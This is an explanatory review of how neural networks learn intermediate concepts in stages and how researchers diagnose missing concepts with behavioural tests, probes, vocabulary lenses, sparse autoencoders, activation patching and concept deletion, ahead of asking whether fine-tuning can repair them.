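# Whether targeted fine-tuning can repair missing intermediate concepts in learned representations

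## What an intermediate concept is and how networks form concepts in stages

A neural network often solves a task by computing something that appears in neither its input nor its answer. For example, a language model might be asked "When is the birthday of Ann's friend?", where the friend is Ben and his birthday is 3 May. To answer from memory, the model has to get from Ann to Ben and then from Ben to 3 May, although Ben's name is in neither the question nor the answer. If the model doesn't identify Ben, or identifies him but doesn't use the result, it can only guess. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Ben the bridge entity.

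A developer who finds such a failure can retrain the model from scratch or try to repair it with a limited amount of further training. Repair is attractive because a single training run may cost millions of dollars, as Liu, Sun and colleagues noted in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). Whether repair works depends on what is missing and why the network lacks it.

### Terms

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using adjustable numbers called weights, then passes the result on. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate list of numbers for each token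 position at every layer. Components called attention heads move information between positions.

The representation of an input is the pattern of numbers, or activations, that the network computes for it at a given layer and position. At the word "friend" in the question about Ann, the representation in an early layer may encode little beyond the word itself, but some layers later it may also encode that the friend is Ben.

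An intermediate concept is a quantity, neither input nor answer, that the network computes in a hidden layer and uses to reach the answer. A hidden layer may contain a quantity that researchers can read out with a probe (a small model trained on the activations) even though no later layer uses it. To test whether the network uses the quantity, researchers also swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes.

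A sub-skill is a task that can be tested alone, such as "Who is Ann's friend?" or "When is Ben's birthday?" A composite task needs the results of several sub-skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks and combined them mechanically into 38 composites. For example, one sub-skill turns a verb into its -ing form, another puts a word in capitals, and the composite turns "run" into "RUNNING". They stressed that this decomposition is part of their design and need not match a model's internal process. For example, a model could answer "When is Ann's friend's birthday?" without identifying Ben if the training text often gave the birthday of "Ann's friend" in those words and the model stored the date under that phrase.

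A gap is a failure that one can trace to an intermediate concept. It takes four forms:

- Absent: no layer computes that Ann's friend is Ben.
- Too late: the network arrives at Ben only after the layers that look up birthdays.
- Inconsistent across contexts: the network arrives at Ben for one wording of the question and not for another.
- Unused: a hidden layer contains Ben, and later layers produce an answer without him.

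Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network. It is targeted when someone chooses the data, the loss or the trainable weights to supply one identified concept. Full retraining starts again from random weights, usually on changed data, and so repeats the whole learning process. Because fine-tuning starts from the end of that process, what happened during it affects the prospects of a repair. The best-understood fact about the process is that networks do not learn everything at once.

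### Broad distinctions before fine ones

The most exact account of staged learning concerns a network too simple for practical use. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a deep linear network, which has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer, and which only multiplies and adds. The input identifies an item and the output lists its properties. In the paper's small example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the properties are "can move", "can fly", "can swim", "has bark" and "has petals". One weight matrix, W1, maps the item to the hidden layer, and another, W2, maps the hidden layer to the properties, so the prediction for an item x is W2W1x. A network with a single matrix and no hidden layer could compute the same functions, so any difference in how the two networks learn is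 due to depth.

The analysis starts from the table of correlations between items and properties. The singular value decomposition, a standard operation, splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a contrast among items with a contrast among properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the data it accounts for. In the example, one mode separates animals from plants and is associated with moving. Another separates the canary from the salmon and is associated with flying and swimming, and another separates the oak from the rose. The animal–plant mode accounts for more of the table than either of the finer modes, so its singular value is larger.

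When the starting weights are small and random, each mode develops on its own schedule. Let a be the strength with which the network has picked up a given mode. Then a follows an S-shaped curve from a small starting value ε up to s, and the time it needs is approximately

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Apart from the logarithm, the time falls in proportion as s rises. To take numbers for illustration, with ε = 0.001 a mode with s = 3 needs 2.7τ and a mode with s = 1 needs 6.9τ.

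The reason is that the update to each matrix in the product W2W1 contains the other matrix as a factor, which makes a grow at a rate proportional to a(s − a). While a is tiny, it barely changes, but once it has grown a little, it grows fast. Strong modes leave this plateau first. In the network with a single matrix, the corresponding time is τ · ln(s/ε), which hardly depends on s (8.0τ and 6.9τ for the same two modes). That network learns all its modes at about the same time, along smooth curves with no plateau.

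In the hidden layer, an item's position on a given distinction is √a times its place in the contrast. While a is near zero for the canary–salmon mode, the two animals have practically the same representation, and the network has a concept of animal but none of bird or fish. Saxe and colleagues showed that, for items that descend from a common family tree, broader branches have larger singular values and are therefore learned first. In earlier work, a more realistic non-linear network had learned in the same order, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had earlier compared their formulas with simulations of deep non-linear networks and found the formulas a reasonable approximation, including the alternation of plateaus and sudden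 improvement.

Between stages, the network makes errors that are not in its training data. In the 2018 model, the prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. The overall average and the animal–plant mode both raise it, because one of the two animals flies, and only the canary–salmon mode lowers it. This rise and fall never occurs in the single-matrix network. A researcher who tested the deep network between these stages would correctly report that the distinction between canaries and salmon was missing, but the network would learn it with more training on the same data.

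More training does not always supply it. Saxe and colleagues also asked when a network can pick out a category that lies buried in noise, and derived a threshold. Let a category consist of K_o items that tend to share K_f features, in a world of N_o items and N_f features. Its coherence is

C = SNR · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. In a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 features with an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features passes (C is about 1.26). By the same formula, one of 30 items and 30 features does not (C is about 0.71). A concept below the threshold is absent for a different reason from a concept that is merely late, and the remedy differs too: the data have to change.

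The theory is limited for two-hop questions because its modes do not depend on one another. The network learns the canary–salmon distinction, which is weaker in the data, after the animal–plant distinction, but it does not build the later distinction out of the earlier one. If the similarity structure of the data gives a middle level of category, such as bird, the largest singular value, the same equations predict that the network learns that level first. In the two-hop question, the second step depends on the first, since the step from Ben to 3 May cannot help answer the question until something has produced Ben.

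### The same example at different stages

If a network learns in stages, the value of a training example may depend on when the network trains on it. Training data attribution methods, which estimate how much a training example shaped a given behaviour, have mostly assigned each example one fixed score. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead measured the score throughout training.

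Influence is the change in the loss on one example, the query, when another example gets slightly more weight in training. The main measure of influence is a covariance, computed by sampling many networks close to the current one and checking whether the losses on the two examples rise and fall together. If they do, learning one example helps with the other. The reasoning comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that treats training as a series of transitions between distinct solutions. During a transition, some sampled networks use the old solution and some use the new one, which adds a term to the covariance. This term is largest when the sample divides evenly between the two solutions, and for the examples on which the solutions differ most. Influence should therefore peak at transitions, and it may change sign.

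They tested this first on the deep linear network of Saxe and colleagues, with eight living things, 15 features and 50 hidden units. Early on, while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow". Later, while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, "dog" interfered with learning "sparrow". This reversal appeared in the covariance measure, in a direct derivation from the equations, and in retraining runs without "dog".

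In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues removed "dog" for only 100 epochs (passes through the data) at various points in training. Removing it at around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to the learning of "cat", and removing it at around epoch 6,000 did the most good, when the network only had left to learn how to tell the two apart. The critical moment came earlier for "sparrow", as expected, because sparrows and dogs separate at a higher branch of the category tree.

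The effect is also visible in language models, though harder to read. In Pythia-14M, a public transformer with 14 million weights, learning either opening or closing brackets at first helped the model learn the other, but this relation reversed as the model learned to distinguish them. The most informative test involved induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence: after "A B" earlier in a text, a second "A" should lead to "B". Attention heads called induction heads learn to do this during training. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained a transformer with 3 million weights for 15,000 steps, each time multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four during a different 500-step window. The induction heads formed earlier when the window was steps 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500, while a window at steps 2,000–2,500 changed little. The earliest windows delayed the heads or prevented stable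 ones from forming.

All these runs shared the same starting weights and order of data, so the differences come from timing, but the result rests on one starting point. It adds to the theory of Saxe and colleagues by showing that whether an example helps or harms a concept depends on the state of the network. Fine-tuning begins after a network's initial training, when examples that would have built a concept early on may have a weaker or opposite effect. This is an inference, because the experiments changed the data during initial training and did not fine-tune a finished model.

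### Compositional sparse parity

Neither line of work so far involves a concept that the network needs in order to compute something else. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) designed a task for that case, which they called compositional multitask sparse parity.

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the number of ones among them is odd and 0 if it is even. In a sparse parity task, the network receives a long string of bits, and the right answer is the parity of a few of them. The network has to learn which few from labelled examples. In the compositional version, several such tasks, or sub-skills, share one string, and control bits at the front indicate which to solve. Each sub-skill uses a separate set of bits. If one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of that sub-skill's bits, and if several are on, it is the parity of all the selected sub-skills'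 bits together.

A small version has two control bits and six task bits. The first sub-skill involves task bits 1 and 4, and the second involves task bits 2 and 6.

| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101101 | 1st and 4th: 1, 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 101101 | 2nd and 6th: 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 101101 | all four: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The parity of the four bits in the last row equals the parity of the two earlier answers, 0 and 1, so a network that already has the two sub-skills only needs to combine their results. When it does, those results are intermediate concepts in the full sense, because the network uses them and they appear in neither the string nor the answer.

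The real experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each of the four sub-skills involved four bits, so the composite of all four involved 16. Michaud and colleagues trained small fully connected networks, with hidden layers of 128 units, either on an equal mix of the four sub-skills and the composite or on the composite alone. They ran each condition from 40 random starting points.

Of the 40 networks trained on the mixed data, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion training samples, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of the 40 trained on the composite alone learned it within 2 billion. Only a fifth of the mixed data were composite examples, so the successful networks had seen far fewer of them than the networks that failed. The networks trained on the mixed data also learned the sub-skills before the composite.

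Parity is unusually hard to learn, which helps explain why the contrast is so sharp. There are about 635,000 ways to pick 4 bits out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to pick 16. A network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still predicts no better than chance, because the last bit can flip the answer, so gradual training has almost no signal to follow. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on mixed data avoid this search by computing the four small parities in the first hidden layer and the parity of those four values in the second, so neither step involves a parity of more than four bits.

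If that is right, depth should matter, and to some extent it did. Networks with two hidden layers learned the composite in 27 of 40 runs, and networks with one hidden layer of the same width learned it in 19. To rule out size as the cause, the researchers widened the single hidden layer to 361 units, which gives about the same number of weights as two layers of 128. These wider networks succeeded in 16 of 40 runs. The difference in speed was larger, with the two-layer networks learning clearly faster in both comparisons.

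The one-layer networks are also the main difficulty for this explanation. They have no second hidden layer in which to combine the four small parities, yet nearly half of them learned the composite with mixed data. The researchers conclude that broad data must have some benefit besides helping networks build later features on earlier ones, but they leave open what it is. They also did not decode the four parities from the first hidden layer, so the two-step account of the deeper networks is likely, but nobody has confirmed it by examining their internal representations.

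A second part of the study comes closer to repair. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of sub-skills, each with its own composite, and then deleted the neurons that mattered least for one of the composites. Accuracy fell quickly, but a further 1,000 training steps on that composite alone restored it at levels of deletion where the network had failed. An untrained network cannot learn the task from 1,000 steps of composite examples, so parts of the mechanism must have survived the deletion.

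The deletions also showed that many neurons served both families. After deleting as much as the first composite would tolerate, the researchers could recover part of the second by retraining in some runs, but none of it in others. The amount of overlap between the two depended on the random starting point. This complicates any attempt to repair one sub-skill by adjusting "its" neurons.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether effects on real tasks are as strong. They note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad body of text. Parity was an extreme choice because partial knowledge does not help predict the answer. With most real composites it helps somewhat, so a network may learn them directly, though more slowly.

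### Order of learning in language models

The parity experiment is strong because of what the researchers removed. The order of learning alone would have proved little, since networks also learn unrelated skills one after another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, for example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network began to improve quickly on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the frequent one. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times one might have expected. They named this the Domino effect.

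They attribute this to competition between the skills. Some training algorithms move every weight by about the same amount and take only the direction from the data. The skill with the larger error signal then determines the direction for nearly every weight, and the network learns the other skill when that signal has faded. In a simplified model trained with such an algorithm, the second skill appeared after a fixed delay, however rare it was. Under plain gradient descent, the delay grew in proportion to the skill's rarity. Adam, the commonly used algorithm, fell in between. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that dependence between tasks produces the same sequence. A researcher who sees one skill follow another during training therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the later skill needs the earlier one.

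The broadest evidence from language models comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues, who followed 91 tasks through the training of public models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. For each task, they noted the first saved checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed level. The order was much the same across models, with rank correlations between pairs of models averaging 0.81 and ranging from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation, and then a long tail of harder and composite tasks.

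In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them and in 3 before both, and all 3 involved the task of naming a word's first letter. These exceptions make up more than a quarter of the cases, which is too many to dismiss, and they suggest that a model can sometimes produce the right output for a composite without using the sub-skills as the researchers defined them. Models also agreed substantially less on the order of emergence when the researchers defined emergence as reaching a given fraction of each model's own best score. They attribute this to weak models, whose best scores are so low that they reach the required fraction early without being able to do the task.

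One of their results suggests that learning the component tasks is not enough for a model to learn the composite. They tried to predict the learning curve of a composite from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The predictions were good when they used both simple tasks and other composites. With simple tasks only, the average error rose in every model, by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composites evidently share something that their components lack, and the natural candidate is whatever a model needs to use one result to produce the next. Scores on composites that required reversing a string mostly stayed at zero throughout the training studied.

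### Subtask losses in arithmetic

Accuracy at widely spaced checkpoints measures learning only coarsely. Researchers can measure it in more detail on arithmetic tasks, where the steps are known exactly. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer transformer only on arithmetic problems. One task was to multiply a five-digit number by a one-digit number, as in 57257 × 2 = 114514.

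The intermediate concept here is the carry. In the example, the last digit gives 7 × 2 = 14, so the network has to write 4 and carry 1. The next digit gives 5 × 2 = 10, and adding the carry makes 11, so it has to write 1 and carry 1 again. The third digit gives 2 × 2 = 4, and adding the carry makes 5, with nothing left to carry. Qiu and colleagues sorted the training examples, digit by digit, into non-overlapping groups: those that need only the product of two digits, those that also need a carry from the neighbouring column, and those that need a carry and produce another for the next column.

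The loss started high in all three groups and dropped first on plain products. It dropped next on digits that use a carry, after a plateau, and last on digits that use a carry and pass one on, where it was quite noisy. The loss on plain products later dropped markedly a second time, which the researchers take as a sign that the network first learned the cases without carries and then adapted to the rest. Networks also learned the simplest subtask first in addition and division.

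We would expect this pattern if the network builds carrying on top of multiplying, but the Domino effect would also produce it between unrelated skills of unequal difficulty. Qiu and colleagues did not train a network without the plain products, and a comparison of that kind is what made the parity result convincing. They measured the loss on different types of example, and a low loss on examples with carries shows that the network gets them right, but not that its hidden activations represent a carry.

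They do offer some evidence from inside the network. In a version with three attention heads that wrote its answers from the last digit to the first, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. Doing this to one head raised the loss on plain products from 0 to 5.6, while doing it to either of the others raised the loss to 0.6 at most. A different head mattered as much for digits that use and pass on a carry. The subtasks therefore depend on different parts of the network, which makes it more plausible that the network treats them as separate steps. It remains unknown whether one part feeds the other, and the heads in a single layer run in parallel.

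The same study includes a case where the architecture or the format leaves no room for intermediate results. The single-layer transformer scored 0% on products of two five-digit numbers. A deeper network scored 79%, and the single-layer one scored 80% when it wrote out the partial products before the answer. More data of the original kind might not have helped, since a single-layer network has few places to store five partial products while adding them.

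The study's findings apply to large language models mostly by analogy. The only large model it tested was GPT-4, an old model by 2026, whose accuracy at multiplication fell from 99% with one-digit numbers to 5% with five-digit numbers. Missing carries or partial products would produce such a decline, but so would several other faults, and Qiu and colleagues did not examine GPT-4's internals or follow its training. Their suggestions about large models, that arithmetic is rare in web text and that people write digits in an inconvenient order for multiplication, are conjectures. Training a one-layer network only on arithmetic pushes the whole layer to specialise in it. A large model trained on occasional arithmetic among billions of other sentences may learn the same steps in the same order, or may memorise common products and never learn to compute a carry.

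## Finding the gap: behavioural tests, probes and interventions

A wrong answer to a composite question does not prove that an intermediate concept is missing. If Ann's friend is Ben, a model that cannot give the birthday of Ann's friend may not know when Ben was born, or it may know both the friendship and the birthday but fail to connect them. To distinguish these cases, researchers test the model's behaviour, look for the concept in the hidden layers, and then change those layers and check whether the answer changes.

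### Testing the sub-skills and the composite

The behavioural test needs only questions and answers. For each person, one asks the two simple questions (about the friend and about the birthday) and, separately, the composite one. One then keeps the people for whom the model answered both simple questions correctly and computes

failure rate = (all sub-skills right, composite wrong) / (all sub-skills right)

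Keeping only the cases where the model gets both facts right matters because errors accumulate. If a model gets 90% of the friends and 90% of the birthdays right, and its errors are independent, it gets both right for only 81% of people. A score of 81% on the composite question would then not indicate a gap.

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) applied this test to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each image showed a grid of cards, and each card listed an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. The model had to pick three mutually compatible items that stayed within budgets for cost and weight and met rules on colour and type. Every puzzle had exactly one solution. The sub-skill was reading a card, which the researchers tested with the whole grid in view.

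With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every card correctly in 362 of 400 puzzles but solved only 5.8% of those 362. Picking three cards at random would solve 1.8%. InternVL3-8B read every card correctly in 389 puzzles and solved 13.4% of them. LLaVA-OneVision-7B read every card correctly in only eight puzzles, too few for a meaningful success rate.

A high failure rate can have uninteresting causes, such as trouble finding cards in the grid or giving the answer in the requested form. To check these, Dai and colleagues kept the cards and the answer format but described the three correct cards directly, so that the model only had to find them. Four models found them in 66–98% of cases but solved only 6–12.5% of the original puzzles.

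However, besides reading and finding cards, the model has to add up costs and check compatibility, and the questions about single cards tested neither. When compatibility was the only rule, the same four models succeeded in 12–48% of cases, even though dropping the other rules makes more answers valid. Some of the failures may therefore come from a weak sub-skill rather than from a failure to combine good ones. The failure rate measures a gap only if the list of sub-skills is complete.

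If the failure rate is near zero, the model has no gap on the tested items, although it may have memorised the composite answers. A high rate could come from any of the four kinds of gap. Dai and colleagues also point out that separate questions trigger separate computations. A model that can read a card when asked may not read it correctly while solving the puzzle, so one has to look at the activations during the composite task.

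### Linear probes

To train a probe, one runs the frozen network on many inputs, records the activations h at one layer and position, and labels each input with the true value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels. Researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs. For a concept with several values, such as the identity of the friend, the probe has a separate w and b for each value and picks the value with the highest score. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

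A probe may score well without reading the concept. If "Ann" appears in both the training and the test questions, the probe can memorise that activations containing "Ann" go with the label "Ben". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task, which gives every word a random label and trains a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no meaning, the second probe can only succeed by memorising words. A score of 95% on the concept is weak evidence that the first probe reads the concept if the control score is 90%, but strong evidence if the control score is 30%.

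Differences in wording can also make a probe's score misleading. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a probe to tell navigation questions from logic questions using the activations of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on text and images. The probe scored 100% at all 32 layers because the navigation questions contained words such as "left" and "forward", while the logic questions contained words such as "True" and "or". They also trained probes on navigation questions alone to remove this cue.

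When a linear probe fails, the concept may be absent, but it may instead be at another layer or position or encoded nonlinearly, or the probe may have had too few examples. Suppose a layer has two activations, each either 1 or −1, and the concept is "yes" when they are equal. No single direction separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, but a probe with one hidden layer could easily learn to do so. Nonlinear probes are therefore worth trying before concluding that a concept is absent. They need even stricter controls, because a powerful enough probe can itself compute the concept from simpler features.

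A probe can succeed even if later layers don't use the information it detects. Dai and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the model began its answer. On eight-card puzzles shown as images, the probes could partly tell whether a given card belonged to the solution. They ranked a card in the solution above one outside it with probability 0.69–0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Probes that predicted whether the model would answer correctly scored only 0.52–0.61 on the equivalent measure. Dai and colleagues did not conclude that the models had solved the puzzles internally, because information about individual cards may not identify a valid set of three.

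### Vocabulary readouts

Probes need labelled examples. A vocabulary readout needs none, because it uses the part of the model that produces words. After the last layer, a language model normalises its activations and multiplies them by a matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same operation to a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

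The softmax turns scores into probabilities. If "Ben" has one of the highest probabilities at a layer while the model processes the question about Ann's friend, that layer probably represents Ben.

The logit lens works only where a middle layer arranges information the same way as the last layer, and early layers often don't. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that it is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens addresses this by training a correction for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output. This training objective is a serious drawback for finding intermediate concepts, because when the model has to pass through an unstated step, the tuned lens tends to skip it and show the final answer. For example, it might show 3 May at a layer that represents Ben.

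In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which relies on cause and effect instead. It measures how a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones. The table of these sensitivities is called the Jacobian. Averaging it over many prompts and positions gives one matrix per layer:

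J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves h unchanged. Because J_ℓ includes effects on later positions and averages over many contexts, the top words are those that an activation generally makes more likely, now or later in the text. Huang and Wang (2026) extended the method to vision-language models in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* and used a word's rank in the list to measure how readable a concept is.

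A concept missing from the list may still be present. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. It showed noise at earlier layers and mostly the upcoming output at later ones. A concept that first shows up at 40% of the depth may therefore have formed earlier and only become readable there, which matters when diagnosing concepts that arrive too late. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a variant, the R-Lens, that reads earlier layers more cleanly.

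The readout also depends on the concept having a suitable name. In one of the models that Huang and Wang studied, "bicycle" is a single token when a space precedes it, but otherwise splits into "b" and "icycle", so they also read concepts through sets of related tokens. An intermediate quantity such as the total cost of two cards may have no convenient word. In activations from images, Huang and Wang found that the same uninformative tokens ranked highest for many different pictures and pushed the object's name down the list. To correct for this, they subtracted the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs before reading the list.

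### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can search for concepts without choosing them in advance. Single neurons are a poor guide, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations at a layer as a weighted sum of directions:

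h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

The directions f, known as features, greatly outnumber the activations in h, but for any one input nearly all the strengths a are zero. Researchers label a feature by examining the inputs that activate it most. In the example of Ann's friend, they would look for a feature that is active whenever the text refers to Ben, even when it doesn't name him.

Not finding such a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The concept may be in the part of h that the sum leaves out, or several features may share it. Feature absorption can also hide it. Suppose one feature stands for tennis and another for tennis rackets. With absorption, a picture of a racket activates the racket feature but not the tennis feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the general feature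 was active when the specific one was, using sparse autoencoders trained on visual data. Ideally, it always would be. The paper found absorption to be a systematic problem, along with a softer form in which the general feature weakens as the specific one gets stronger.

Absorption can look like one of the four gaps. If the feature for Ben is active with one wording but not another, the network's concept may be inconsistent across contexts, or a more specific feature may be active instead with the second wording. A linear probe trained on one wording and tested on the other can help distinguish these explanations.

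### Activation patching

To find out whether later layers use what an activation contains, researchers can replace it. Suppose that Eve's brother is Dan, whose birthday is 9 June. Activation patching then works as follows:

1. Run the donor question "Where does Eve's brother live?" and store the activation at the word "brother" in one layer.
2. Run "When is the birthday of Ann's friend?" and, in the same layer, replace the activation at the word "friend" with the stored one.
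3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the answer.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of questions. The success rate is the share of pairs in which the answer becomes the birthday of the person in the donor question.

If the answer changes from 3 May to 9 June, the activation represented Dan. If it had represented only Eve, the model would have given the birthday of Eve's friend. The activation is also unlikely to have represented the date, because the donor question asked for a place.

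Dai and colleagues used patching to turn wrong answers into right ones. They took puzzles that a model had solved and made one card outside the solution look attractive, with a low cost and weight and the right colour, while leaving it incompatible with the others. The solution stayed the same, but the model sometimes fell for the altered card. For four-card puzzles, they collected 99 such cases from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They then replaced the activations of the whole prompt in one layer with those from the original puzzle (a matched donor) or from an unrelated puzzle that the model had solved (a mismatched donor). Their measure for layer ℓ was

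Δ_ℓ = success rate with matched donors − success rate with mismatched donors

The subtraction guards against effects that any replacement would have. At the first layer, matched donors restored the right answer in 96% of cases and mismatched ones in none, as expected, because replacing everything after the first layer is almost the same as showing the model the original puzzle. The more useful finding is that matched donors still succeeded in 88% of cases at layer 24 but in only 3% at layer 27, where mismatched donors succeeded in 2%. By then, the model had evidently already extracted the relevant information from the prompt. This does not mean that the error arose between those two layers, and Dai and colleagues describe the result only as the range of depths in which a replacement can help.

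The effect of patching depends on the position as well as the layer. Replacing only the activations at image positions gave a Δ of 0.96 at the first layer and 0.37 at layer 24. Replacing only those at text positions had no effect in the earliest layers but gave 0.36 at layer 24. Replacing both at layer 24 gave 0.88. So when patching has no effect, the concept may be at a different position, the replacement may have come too late, or another copy of the old value may have determined the answer.

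Patching also requires a related input that the model gets right. This experiment used cases in which the model solved a puzzle but failed after a small change to it, and these became rare as puzzles got harder. With eight cards, there were only six such cases for Gemma-3-4B. The results may not carry over to puzzles that a model can't solve in any version.

### Deleting a concept

Patching can show that an activation is enough to change the answer. To test whether the network needs a concept, researchers try to delete it. The usual method takes the direction w of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, and removes that component from the activations:

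h′ = h − (h · w)w

Researchers commonly conclude that a network relied on a concept if trying to delete the concept lowers task accuracy, and that the network did not use it if accuracy does not fall. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion does not remove the concept.

Most of the experiments used four-layer networks of five architectures, including transformers and Mamba, a design that updates a running state instead of using attention. The networks learned to track the parity of a string of bits, the combined effect of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. For a Mamba network on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58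 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

Jiang explains this with a layer that stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y). If the first probe reads only the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. Whether the deletion hurts the network's performance depends on which copy the later layers use. In the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, although the information was still there. In the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%.

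A better test repeats the process, training a probe, removing its direction and training another on what remains, until no linear probe does better than chance or a limit is reached. Researchers then compare the effect of deleting all the collected directions from the running network with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. This reversed the result for parity and permutations, showing that networks that had seemed not to need the concept depended on it heavily. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the networks lost 78–98% of their accuracy above chance when the collected directions were deleted, and at most 4% when random ones were.

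This test also has limits. In the bracket task, it removed 100 of 128 dimensions, and random deletions of that size were also very damaging, so Jiang compared it with random deletion at 32 dimensions. The transformer and the two Mamba variants lost 56–83% under the test, and less than 4% when random directions were deleted. Pretrained language models with 130 and 160 million weights lost 89% and 71% on parity, but only 4 of 16 erasures reduced the probes to chance.

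One of the small networks also represented a concept that a linear probe missed. In a single run of Mamba on parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where guessing gives 50%, yet the network solved the task as well as before. Because this was the last layer, the parity must have remained there in a form that the linear probe could not detect.

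*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same pattern in larger language models. Removing the directions that encode a text's language reduced the existing probe's accuracy to 24–36% in three of four models, but retrained probes stayed above 99.7%. A drop in an existing probe's accuracy therefore does not prove that a concept is gone.

Jiang also found that the layer where a concept is most readable can differ from the one where disturbing it does the most harm. In Pythia-160M on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction reduced performance most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. Probe accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose which layer to repair.

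### Similar probe scores, different effects

Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared probes and interventions in two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. The test questions contained only text. A navigation question describes a series of steps and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. Probes predicted whether the walk ended ahead of or behind the start with 84.2% accuracy in Chameleon-7B and 82.5% in BAGEL, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer.

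For the intervention, the researchers calculated the direction between a model's average activations for text and for images, and removed this component while the model answered. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on logic questions by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. In BAGEL, they used the direction from the part of the model that interprets images. Removing it did not lower accuracy more on navigation than on logic (the difference was −7.3 points), and the effect was within the range seen when removing random directions.

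Similar probe scores therefore did not predict similar effects. But the intervention removed the direction between text and images, not the one the endpoint probe read, so the comparison does not show that BAGEL leaves its knowledge of the endpoint unused. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues used probes restricted to the removed direction to tell navigation from logic, the scores did differ, at 100% in Chameleon-7B and 72.9% in BAGEL. The interventions differed too, with full removal at one layer of Chameleon-7B and 30% removal at seven layers of BAGEL. Jiang's results are a further reason not to conclude much from the lack of an effect when one direction is removed. Removing 16 directions from BAGEL did cause damage, but it hurt the control tasks (32.3 points) more than the spatial ones (19.7 points), so it provides little evidence about spatial concepts in particular.

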